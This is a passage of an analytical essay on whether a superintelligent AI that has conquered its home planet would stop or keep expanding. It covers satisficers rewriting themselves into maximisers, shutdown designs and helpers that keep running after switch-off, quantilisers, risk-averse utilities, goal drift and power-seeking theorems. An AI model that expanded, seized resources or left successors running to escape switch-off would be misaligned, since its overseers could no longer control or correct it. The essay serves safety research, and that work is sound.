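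Until the deadline, the AI has the usual reason to check whether it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a LessWrong reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, notes that short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable, but a deadline a million years away would hardly reduce their value.

### Goals that recur every year

Suppose the AI's goal is to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Once a year ends, nobody can change its output, but there is always a next year to protect. One reply to Bostrom is that it would therefore be irrational for the AI to seize a planet to check its count, because doing so could interfere with the following year's production. Turning the whole Earth into computers might cause a geological disaster, provoke human resistance, or even anger an all-powerful creator, if there is one. None of these is likely, but each is more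 likely than a miscount that has survived thousands of recounts.

This reply is much stronger before the AI has defeated its rivals than after. Human resistance is the most obvious danger, and in the 2013 scenario it has ended. The AI could also avoid a geological disaster by leaving the planet's crust alone and building its computers from asteroids, which would protect the factory but count as expansion. The remaining dangers are accidents, colonies that turn against the AI, conflict with civilisations around other stars, and interference from whoever might be running a simulation. Defeating every rival on one planet removes none of these, and a larger territory makes the first three more likely.

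The AI's choice also depends on how long a disaster would stop production. Let *δ* be the chance of a miscount in any one year, *r* the chance that seizing more resources causes a disaster, and *N* the number of years the AI plans for. If the extra resources would prevent all miscounts, the AI can expect them to save *δN* years of correct production. If a disaster would end production forever, the expected loss is *rN* years, so the AI seizes the resources only if *δ* is greater than *r*. If a disaster would stop production for only one year, the expected loss is *r* years, and the AI seizes them if *δN* is greater than *r*.

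With *δ* at one in a trillion and *r* at one in a million, an AI stays at home however far ahead it plans if a disaster would be permanent. If a disaster would set it back only a year, it would seize the resources if it planned for more than a million years. So a patient AI with a recurring goal would hold back only if a disaster would do lasting damage, as losing control of a colony might well do.

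### Rewards for halting

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* starts from Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips and asks whether the AI would stop if its goal were only to reach some probability of success, such as 99%. The post argues that a program instructed to halt when it is 99% sure only has to be 99% sure, without also having to know that it is. This avoids an apparent regress in which the AI would have to be sure that it was 99% sure, then sure of that, and so on without end. The 99% threshold is a satisficer's threshold, and it works only as long as the AI keeps the instruction.

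A commenter suggested instead changing the goal to making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible. The AI would keep checking until halting was worth more to it than a further reduction in doubt. This goal penalizes delay, so the earlier formula applies with hours in place of units of resources. If each hour of checking removes about 63% of the remaining doubt and each hour of delay reduces the AI's utility by 10^−9, an AI with an initial doubt of one in a million halts after about seven hours. A round trip to the star nearest to the Sun takes more than eight years even at the speed of light, and that delay would reduce the AI's utility by about 7 × 10^−5, at least 70 times what it could gain by removing all its doubt.

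The penalty for delay has to suit the task. If the penalty is 0.01 per hour and making the clips takes 200 hours, the AI loses 2 and gains only 1. It would do better to halt at once with no clips.

Without a penalty for delay, an instruction to halt may take effect far too late. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagined an AI whose goal is to make ten paperclips and then shut down. If it started straight away, people nearby might interrupt it. If such an interruption is more likely than a failed takeover, the AI conquers the planet first and then prepares for ages. When usable energy begins to run out, a factory surrounded by layers of armour makes exactly ten paperclips, and the AI shuts down forever. The commenter acknowledged that the probabilities might not work out this way, but the example shows that an AI that eventually shuts down for good can still expand first.

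The reward has the same loophole as a ban on leaving the planet, because the AI could build a second machine to continue the checking and then switch itself off. Its designers could require it to stop every machine it programs, but it might then persuade a person to build one. One commenter on the puzzle argued that if the rule covered everything the AI had influenced, the AI would have to kill everybody, since its mere existence would have affected us all.

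Another commenter on the puzzle preferred to penalize the AI for using resources. The penalty would also cover resources used by any agents acting on the AI's behalf, so the AI would gain nothing by having a successor do the checking. Another suggestion was to have the AI seek the highest confidence it can reach with a fixed amount of resources. It would probably use the full amount, and it might doubt whether it had stayed within the limit, but any resources it used to check would also count towards the limit.

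## Whether an AI content with enough would stay that way

A satisficer can stop without being certain that it has succeeded. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it thinks there is a 90% chance that it has made ten and a 10% chance that it has made none, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no need to count again. A bounded maximiser would keep counting as long as counting carried no risk. A satisficer therefore seems better suited to staying on a planet it has conquered. But a superintelligent AI could probably rewrite its own code, including the rule that makes it stop at its threshold.

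### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Sandberg on the calculations about intergalactic probes, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that turning into a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. His argument starts from an inequality. If *U* is utility and E is expected value, then in general

E(*U*, if the agent maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U*, if the same agent satisfices *U*).

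This holds because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes accepts a worse one. Armstrong allowed one exception, when other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. That could happen during the war in the 2013 scenario if the rivals joined forces against any among them that could never be satisfied, but after the war nobody is left on the planet to punish the AI.

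The inequality alone gives a satisficer no reason to change, because a satisficer isn't looking for the highest expected utility. Armstrong's second step is to argue that becoming a maximiser can be easier than planning how to reach the threshold. Suppose the AI can reach its threshold only by running a mine and a factory for a century, which involves thousands of decisions. It could plan them all, or it could change one line of its code, from "accept any action that reaches the threshold" to "take the best action", and leave the planning to the maximiser it becomes. If it can foresee that the maximiser would reach the threshold, changing the line is itself an acceptable action, and is much easier to find than a plan for the whole century. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this move.

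So far, the argument shows only that a satisficer may rewrite itself, not that it wants to, as the title claims. One reader asked why it would, since a satisficer that needed to act like a maximiser could do so without rewriting itself. Another reader, BruceyB, answered with a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself.

Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show, which opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, he offers her 10. Sally knows all this in advance. She also knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected utility before the toss is therefore

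- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the maximiser reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself before the game begins.

The example assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable offer, but a less eager satisficer would have the same problem. If she would refuse the 9 paperclips with probability *p*, her expected utility beforehand is 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only if she is certain to refuse. She could make refusal certain without becoming a maximiser, by raising her threshold to 10 for the evening or adding a rule to refuse the first offer. Either change also gives her an expected 9 paperclips.

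Sally wouldn't need to change anything if she chose a complete strategy before the game and then stuck to it, as agents following updateless decision theory do. Armstrong thought this supported his conclusion, because such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. If it also doubted that it could work out every strategy in advance, it might become a maximiser as a precaution. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to a satisficer, since it could choose freely whenever several strategies reached the threshold.

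In Sally's game, only one strategy meets a threshold of 9, because 9 is the most that any player can expect. With a threshold of 8.5, she could take the first offer and stay as she was. The pressure to maximise depends on how close the threshold is to the best achievable result. An AI with enough metal for a billion clips could waste nearly all of it if it wanted only a million, but would have to use all of it if it wanted a billion.

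An unreachable threshold causes a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies this in a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The program values each machine by subtracting the threshold from its average payout and multiplying the result by the machine's share of past plays. Suppose machine A pays 10 on average and machine B pays 8. If the threshold is 9, A's value is positive and grows with every play, so the program settles on A. If the threshold is 12, both values are negative, and playing either machine lowers its value. The program then keeps switching between them indefinitely, playing A about twice as often as B.

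If an AI's planet could not meet its threshold, the AI would likewise have reason to keep looking for something better, including on other planets. It could stop looking if it lowered its threshold to match what it found at home. But a rule that adjusts the threshold to what the AI can achieve could also raise it, and an AI that has just conquered a planet can achieve far more than before.

### An AI that already has enough

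The AI in the 2013 scenario has already reached its threshold. As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a satisficer in that position has no incentive to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that becoming one would also meet the threshold. He added that if remaining a satisficer were always enough, the AI would be content from the start and never get anything done. This second point doesn't apply to an AI that has already made its clips, but the first does, so the AI has no reason either to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so.

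The AI's behaviour then depends on how it chooses among acceptable actions, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong calls this definition "underdefined" because it allows many pathological behaviours. A paperclip maker that needs a million clips and already has two million could do nothing, become a maximiser or launch self-replicating probes, and any of these would fit the definition. If it considers the simplest actions first, it will probably do nothing. If it picks at random, its behaviour depends more on what most acceptable plans involve, and a later theorem suggests that satisficers tend to seek power.

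A satisficer can accept becoming a maximiser, and it would then be unlikely to change back, because doing so would normally lower its expected utility. Even a tiny daily chance of rewriting itself this way would therefore add up over billions of years.

Designers might try to prevent this by requiring that the AI's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. Armstrong expected such an AI to blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that it has ten clips and a 5% chance that it has none, which gives an expected utility of 9.5. If it looks in the warehouse, there is a 5% chance that this figure will drop to zero, whereas it stays at 9.5 if the AI never looks. An AI that switched itself off for this reason would not resume expansion, but it would leave its clips unguarded and any machines it had already sent out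 unsupervised.

### Two ways to set a limit

Another reader objected that Armstrong's satisficer limits the wrong thing. It first works out the expected number of clips and then ignores anything above 9, which makes its utility min(E[clips], 9), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The reader found it more natural to ignore every clip after the ninth in each possible outcome and then take the average, E[min(clips, 9)]. A gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 clips, and otherwise none, shows how far apart the two definitions are:

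| Action | E[clips] | min(E[clips], 9) | E[min(clips, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take the gamble | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10^−100 |

An agent that follows Armstrong's definition finds the two actions equally good, even though the gamble will almost certainly leave it with nothing. An agent that follows the reader's definition would never take the gamble. It also has a strong reason not to become a maximiser that counts every clip, because that maximiser would take the gamble and lose the nine clips.

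Armstrong answered a similar proposal by saying that an agent with a limit inside its utility function is a maximiser with bounded utility. He and the commenter who had made the proposal agreed that their remaining dispute was about words, since a satisficer tends to become a maximiser and a bounded maximiser already is one. The choice between them still matters for an AI that is supposed to stop, because a bounded maximiser has reason to protect its limit, while a satisficer has no reason to remain a satisficer. However, the bounded maximiser keeps checking whether it has reached its limit, whereas a satisficer can tolerate some doubt.

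The same commenter also suggested an upper limit, making utility 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would make far too many. But it would still accept the gamble in the table, because the expected number of clips is 10. To rule that out, the limits would have to apply to the number of clips the agent actually makes.

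A satisficer might also want enough of several things. One reader thought this would make it safer, because maximising one of them could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that several thresholds can be combined into one. If the agent wants at least *N*₁ of *U*₁ and *N*₂ of *U*₂, it can work with the smaller of the two surpluses,

*U*₃ = min(*U*₁ − *N*₁, *U*₂ − *N*₂),

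and aim for an expected *U*₃ above zero. Nothing then prevents it from turning into a maximiser of *U*₃.

But that maximiser may be fairly harmless. Suppose the AI wants at least a million clips and a score of at least 90 out of 100 for an untouched wilderness. The wilderness score can exceed its threshold by at most 10, so *U*₃ can't be higher than 10. The maximiser therefore has no use for more than 1,000,010 clips, apart from spares. The rewrite is much more dangerous if every part of the goal can increase without limit.

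### Machines that carry on

A satisficer can also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. One of Armstrong's readers noted that it could do this even if its designers had prevented it from changing its own code. It might also build a self-replicating machine that makes paperclips, which would be far simpler than a maximiser and still extremely dangerous. These machines might keep running after the satisficer had enough clips.

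In his 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tim Tyler argued that engineers could build a superintelligence that switches itself off at a set time, on request or after finishing a task. A maximiser normally resists being switched off because it can achieve nothing afterwards, but its designers also decide how much utility it assigns to being off. If it expects a utility of 1,000 from staying on, they can assign 1,000 to being off too, and keep the two figures equal as its expectations change. The AI then loses nothing by stopping, but it also gains nothing, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working.

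Tyler thought it was harder to say what has to stop. The biologist Richard Dawkins has argued that an animal's genes also have effects beyond its body, as when beavers build dams. An AI's reach could extend much further, through machines it builds and others it hires. It has good reason to use them, because they give it more power and make it harder to disable with a single attack. Its owners might switch off the central computer and find that many helpers were still working on the original task.

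The meaning of "off" is also unclear. Designers could forbid the AI from taking any positive action after a certain date, but they would have to define "positive action". The AI might also destroy itself to make sure it could never start up again and break the rule. Tyler pointed out that nobody could then reuse the machine, and that the method of destruction might have side effects, for example if the AI used a nuclear bomb.

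An AI that knows when it will stop poses a further problem, whether or not it cares what happens afterwards. Suppose it is due to switch off in 2100. If it cares what happens to its clips after that, it has reason to leave guards behind to continue its work. If it doesn't care, it may cause problems that appear only after 2100, such as waste that starts to leak in 2101. Tyler compared this to a theory of ageing in which harmful genes accumulate if they take effect late in life. Self-replicating probes would be much worse than leaking waste. An AI that cared only about the years before 2100 might launch them in 2090 for a small benefit and ignore what they did to the galaxy afterwards.

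Tyler proposed several remedies:

- Before switching off, the AI goes through a quiet period in which its utility depends on not doing any of the things that earned it utility before. This gives it a reason to make sure that its helpers will stop when told to.
- The AI treats machines it has built as part of its own body and switches them off too. It keeps track of subcontractors and tells them to stop.
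- Designers spell out in detail what "off" means.
- People regularly switch the AI off and inspect it.

The quiet period could work well on a single planet, because an order reaches every machine in a fraction of a second. A probe 50 light-years away would receive the order 50 years later, so a quiet period of one year would end long before the AI knew whether the probe had obeyed. The AI could avoid this by never sending a machine too far away to contact quickly, but in the 2013 scenario it may have launched copies of itself during the war.

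Treating every machine as part of the AI's body could even cause expansion. If a probe stops responding, the AI can't be sure that its whole body is off, and it may send a second probe to find the first. Subcontractors are harder to track because they can hire their own. Regular inspections require someone to carry them out, but the AI in the scenario has defeated its creators. Tyler claimed only that his remedies would be "pretty effective", and he expected people to be reluctant to switch off such useful machines.

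### Designs that avoid maximising

Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* tries to list what designers would need to add to a satisficer to get the modest agent that most people imagine. The agent should not have large effects for small gains, and it should not effectively help a maximiser with the same goal. The second condition covers successors, because an AI that builds a paperclip maximiser has helped one. Armstrong also wanted the agent not to put up effective resistance to an agent with the opposite goal, so an AI that met his conditions would let an enemy destroy its paperclips rather than fight a war across the galaxy. A commenter objected that an ordinary satisficer would use everything it had against an enemy that pushed it below its threshold. Armstrong agreed and said he wanted to avoid that behaviour.

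These are descriptions of good behaviour, and someone would still have to turn them into code. One commenter suggested having the satisficer consider plans in increasing order of effort and harmful side effects. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would try adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. Another commenter warned that a harmful plan may take hardly more effort than a harmless one. A self-replicating probe, for example, takes little effort to launch and can consume a galaxy. Ordering plans this way would keep the AI at home only if the AI counted everything the probe's descendants did.

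Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016) proposed limiting how hard an AI searches for the best action. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

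A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as that of human factory managers. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones whose probabilities add up to *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what managers would do. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

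A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a billion involves launching a self-replicating probe, and that this plan would produce the most clips. A maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% would choose it with probability 100 × 10^−9, or one in ten million. For any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the ordinary behaviour.

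The design has no special rule about successors. It makes a dangerous successor unlikely only if building one is very unlikely under ordinary behaviour, but people do build powerful AIs. If one ordinary plan in a thousand included a dangerous successor, and those plans ranked highest, the quantiliser would choose such a plan 10% of the time. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If each decision has a one in ten million chance of launching a probe, the chance of at least one launch in ten million decisions is about 63%, and the probe could then keep copying itself without any further decision by the quantiliser.

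Breaking a plan into steps weakens the limit further. Suppose a probe requires ten steps, each of which has an independent one in a thousand chance under ordinary behaviour. The whole sequence then has a chance of 10^−30, and a quantiliser that chooses complete plans can raise this to at most 10^−28. One that chooses each step separately can raise the chance of each step to one in ten, and that of the sequence to 10^−10. Choosing complete plans is safer but much harder to compute. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, as a reply to a reader who had brought up Taylor's work noted in a 2026 exchange about risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter.

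An aspiration-based agent aims for a range of acceptable results instead of maximising a quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; corrected version 2025) describes a way to build one that tracks several quantities at once. For example, the agent might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. It then has to make the expected totals fall within the acceptable range.

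The agent does this by passing part of the target on at each step. Suppose it should make 10 clips on average, but an old machine can make at most 8 and a new one makes at least 12. The agent can toss a coin to choose the machine, then aim for 8 with the old one or 12 with the new one, which averages 10. That number becomes its target for the next decision. If the target covers two quantities, the agent works out the results of three reference plans, which form the corners of a triangle. It can hit any target inside the triangle by combining the plans. With more quantities, it needs one more plan than there are quantities.

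Dima and colleagues prove that the method hits the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The computation needed to prepare a plan grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Usually many plans hit the target, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. Designers need these criteria because the guarantee covers only averages. For example, a plan with an even chance of making no clips or two million clips would meet a target of one million.

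Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, this agent has a reason not to build a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser would overshoot the agent's upper limit. But the proof covers tasks that end, and the total doesn't include anything a successor does afterwards, much like the waste that leaks after Tyler's switch-off date. Even before the task ends, the agent wouldn't notice a successor making something it doesn't measure. Designers could also have the agent count the machines still running at the end, with a target of zero. The agent would then have to find and stop its helpers before finishing, and it would face Tyler's problem of deciding which machines to count.

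### Keeping a limit under reflection and pressure

Another option is to keep the maximiser and choose a utility function that it has no reason to change. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends the function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* determines how quickly extra money loses its value. With *α* = 0.01, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe.

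Forethought argues that an intelligent AI wouldn't reason its way out of this odd preference. The AI maximises expected utility, so its preferences are consistent and nobody can exploit it through a series of losing trades. If an AI with this utility function refuses one such bet, it also refuses any number of independent repeats, unlike some cautious agents, which refuse a single bet but accept a hundred because the wins and losses average out.

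This AI never reaches its maximum utility, so it always has something to gain from another planet. Once it has $10,000, however, all further wealth could raise its utility by only e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, so almost any danger would keep it on its home planet. It would also want its successors to share its utility function, because it would consider a successor that risked everything for a galaxy a bad bet.

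The argument applies to an AI that already has these preferences, and training may only approximate them. Forethought cites initial experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which language models that learned to be risk-averse with small stakes were still substantially but imperfectly risk-averse with astronomically large ones. Those gambles were tests, and nobody can safely train an AI on a real opportunity to seize a planet.

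An AI's goal can also change without any reasoning on its part. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested language models that had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker models that had already strayed, and could see a record of their actions, they often strayed too and failed to correct themselves. The paper also warns that a model may mistake an instrumental goal for its main one.

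An AI that had fought for its planet would be at risk of this mistake, because it would have spent the war pursuing conquest as a means to something else. The experiment is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the models got their goal from a written instruction and had no way to protect it from change. But to last for billions of years, an AI will have to replace its parts and hand its work over to new versions of itself. If the first new version learns its job from the records of the war, it will find many examples of taking territory and very few of being content with it.

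## How likely an AI is to have goals that one planet can satisfy

Even an AI that never changes will stop at its own planet only if the planet can satisfy its goals. The paperclip maker that wants a million clips has such a goal by assumption, but a real AI would get its goals from its designers and its training. We can estimate how often those goals would be satiable and local by counting how many possible goals favour expansion, or by looking at how training produces goals.

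### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and an optimal agent collects as much reward over time as it can.

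"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures how much power a state gives an agent by the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets 2/3, because it picks the better one, and an agent with nine to choose from gets 9/10.

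The proof works by swapping rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so he should go left. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it better to go right. The same swap turns each set of values that favours death into a different set that favours survival. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, four favour survival.

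This argument requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that everything the agent could do in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger. Turner and colleagues showed that in that case "most" reward functions favour the larger set, meaning that at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour it as favour the smaller set. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened this result by showing that if the larger set contains *n* separate copies of the smaller, at least *n* times as many reassignments favour the larger set.

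Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely, whereas real agents are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. They also note that they haven't proved that AIs will accumulate resources at the expense of others, though they conjecture that optimal agents tend to do so if they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

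### Nine ways to leave and one way to stay

Suppose that an AI can reach one lasting outcome by staying at home and nine by expanding. If the ten utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome requires expansion nine times out of ten. Counting also gives this result. Of the 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different utilities to the outcomes, 362,880, or one in ten, give the highest utility to staying at home.

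A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes is no more likely to stay home. If five of the ten outcomes reach its threshold, staying home is one of them half the time, and the AI then picks it one time in five. It therefore stays in 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of cases. In this example, the AI usually expands even if it never turns itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong worried a satisficer might.

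Turner and Tadepalli proved the general result for satisficers, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable. In the two of six assignments where death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, it chooses at random between death and one of the fruits. Overall, it survives two times in three. No assignment makes death more likely than survival, but most make them equally likely.

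The theorem also covers agents that pick the worst outcome available. Such an agent would also leave home nine times in ten, because each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the worst. The nine-in-ten figure therefore depends only on how many outcomes lie beyond the planet, not on whether the AI has a use for extra resources.

The result can change completely if the AI chooses differently among acceptable outcomes. The satisficer in the theorem treats them all alike, but one that considered staying at home first, because it was the simplest plan, would stay whenever that was acceptable.

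| How the AI chooses among the ten outcomes | Chance that it stays at home |
|---|---|
| Takes the best | 10% |
| Takes the worst | 10% |
| Picks at random from the five that are acceptable | 10% |
| Stays if home is one of the five that are acceptable | 50% |

A similar point applies to quantilisers, which pick at random from the best ordinary plans. Turner and Tadepalli's result for them assumes that every outcome is equally ordinary. But in Taylor's design, launching a probe is very unusual, so a quantiliser would still rarely choose it.

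### Goals that make outcomes equal

If an AI wants only a million paperclips on its home planet and already has them, all ten outcomes may have the same utility. Swapping equal utilities between outcomes changes nothing, so no reassignment favours expanding or staying. The theorem still holds, because zero is at least nine times zero, but it no longer predicts whether the AI will expand. An AI that broke the tie at random would still expand nine times in ten, but if expansion put the paperclips at even a slight risk, the AI would always stay.

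Suppose that this risk reduces the utility of each expansion outcome to 0.999999, while staying is worth 1. The AI now has a reason to stay, but nine out of ten reassignments of these numbers favour expansion. One of them gives 1 to settling around a particular star and 0.999999 to everything else, including staying at home. The theorem counts this goal and the original equally, though this one would be an odd goal to give a paperclip maker. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others.

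If each outcome's utility is drawn at random from a continuous range, an AI will almost never have a goal that one planet can satisfy. The chance that two outcomes have exactly the same utility is zero, so the AI would care about every difference between outcomes, even the position of one grain of sand near a distant star. An AI that wants a million paperclips on its home planet ignores nearly all such differences.

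Turner and Tadepalli make a similar assumption when they discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They argue that a learning program that explores well will tend to leave the first room, provided that each kind of item brings a different positive reward, but would stay there if rewards were constant. They also expect any reasonable training method to teach a program to stay put if it gets a reward only for being at the starting point. If the reward were instead for finishing the game, a capable program would have reason to explore the whole temple.

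The share of AIs that stay at home therefore depends mostly on how many have local, satiable goals. Let *s* be the share of AIs whose goals the home planet satisfies and that have at least a slight reason not to leave. If all the others have random goals over the ten outcomes, the chance that an AI stays is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/10.

The chance of staying is 10% if *s* is zero and 55% if *s* is one half. With a million ways to expand instead of nine, the second term almost disappears, and the chance is very nearly *s*. The theorems show that AIs with random goals would rarely stay, but they don't determine the value of *s*.

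### Whether the count predicts anything

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI. Designers don't pick reward functions at random. He gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among these acts would rank another act above helping, but that doesn't make a moderately decent person likely to harm her.

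He also questions whether the reassigned goals are relevant to any actual AI. An AI with a particular goal acts on that goal and has no reason to consider what it would do with another. The count is useful for prediction only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of the other goals, and that needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

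Thorstad also objects that the theorem can imply a preference for harmless behaviour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Most reward functions favour entering a room, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

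The same method works on the ten outcomes. Suppose the AI could stay at home and sing any one of 91 songs forever. There are now 91 ways to stay and nine to expand, so an AI with random utilities stays 91% of the time. If the AI regards the songs as much the same, it gives them similar values and the count no longer predicts its choice. If it cares about every difference, designers can keep it at home by teaching it more songs. Thorstad argues that, either way, the theorem doesn't show that there is a lasting threat.

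A defender of the theorem could reply that an AI can sing around other stars too. If each song has one version at home and nine elsewhere, only a tenth of the outcomes are at home, and the AI again expands nine times in ten. This answers the objection for activities the AI can also do elsewhere, but not for those possible only at home. But the predicted chance that the AI stays home has moved from 10% to 91% and back without any change in the AI's abilities or in what it is like to want something. The prediction depends on how the future is divided into outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine which division is right.

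### Wanting power and wanting it enough

Like Gallow, Thorstad separates what would help an agent from what it would pursue. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim that an AI would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

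This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would destroy its creators, but a weaker reason to think it would stay at home afterwards. Unlike robbing a bank, mining a lifeless planet may harm nobody. An AI that cared about fairness and welfare could fill the galaxy with probes without violating either value, unless it thought somebody might live there. For its values to hold it back, one of them would have to oppose expansion itself, such as a wish to leave nature untouched.

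Having several goals can make an AI less likely to stop. The AI in the 2013 scenario is satisfied only if its planet can satisfy all of its goals. If it has ten goals, and there is an independent 90% chance that the planet can satisfy each one, the chance that the planet can satisfy all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

### Random desires and better-than-average odds

Gallow also assumes that an AI's desires are random, but he reaches a different conclusion from the theorems. If we know nothing about an AI's desires and it chooses among *n* acts, we might expect it to choose each act with probability 1/*n*. Gallow finds that three kinds of act are more likely than that: acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the AI's present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards acquiring resources.

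The bias against leaving things to chance could keep some AIs at home. Suppose an AI can predict what happens if it stays, while each of nine plans for expansion could lead to any of thousands of outcomes. If the utility of each outcome is random, the good and bad outcomes within each plan roughly cancel out, so all nine plans have an expected utility near the middle of the range. Staying has only one outcome, whose utility is above the middle about half the time. The AI therefore stays in about half of cases, compared with one in ten if it could predict the outcome of every option. A superintelligent AI that could predict the results of expansion precisely would lose this reason to stay.

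The other two biases are less decisive. A tendency to preserve desires helps an AI whether or not its desires can be satisfied. A preference for more choices may favour expansion, since other planets offer possibilities that the home planet doesn't, but staying at home keeps open the choice of launching probes later. Gallow stresses that a preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for resources or power, although the two may coincide in particular decisions.

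Gallow's test does not always account for what several plans have in common. In the original example with ten outcomes, the AI has a one in ten chance of choosing each plan: staying at home or heading for one of nine stars. No single plan for expansion is more likely than staying. But all nine expansion plans begin with building a probe, so the AI has a 90% chance of building one.

In an online discussion of Gallow's paper, a reader raised the related objection that more control over the future is very valuable for the vast majority of random utility functions, so most AIs would gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what an AI with random desires would do in that situation. He also distinguished an AI that chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it from one that makes a new choice at each step. This distinction makes no difference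 in the ten-outcome example, because the AI knows where each step leads and its desires stay the same.

### What training might make an AI want

Gallow and his critics disagree about AIs with random desires, but such AIs may never exist. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the goals that matter are the ones future AI systems will actually have. Human intentions, technical limits and training methods will all constrain those goals. They would like both sides to pay more attention to the goals AIs are most likely to have, or to explain why those goals might be more or less arbitrary.

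Some people expect training to produce close to arbitrary goals. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, current methods can give a superintelligent AI an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Its instrumental goals would be more predictable, just as drivers have many destinations but almost all of them stop for fuel. This comparison fits an AI that still has something to achieve, but a driver who has arrived and plans to stay doesn't need more fuel. The comparison doesn't show how many AIs would ever finish achieving their goals.

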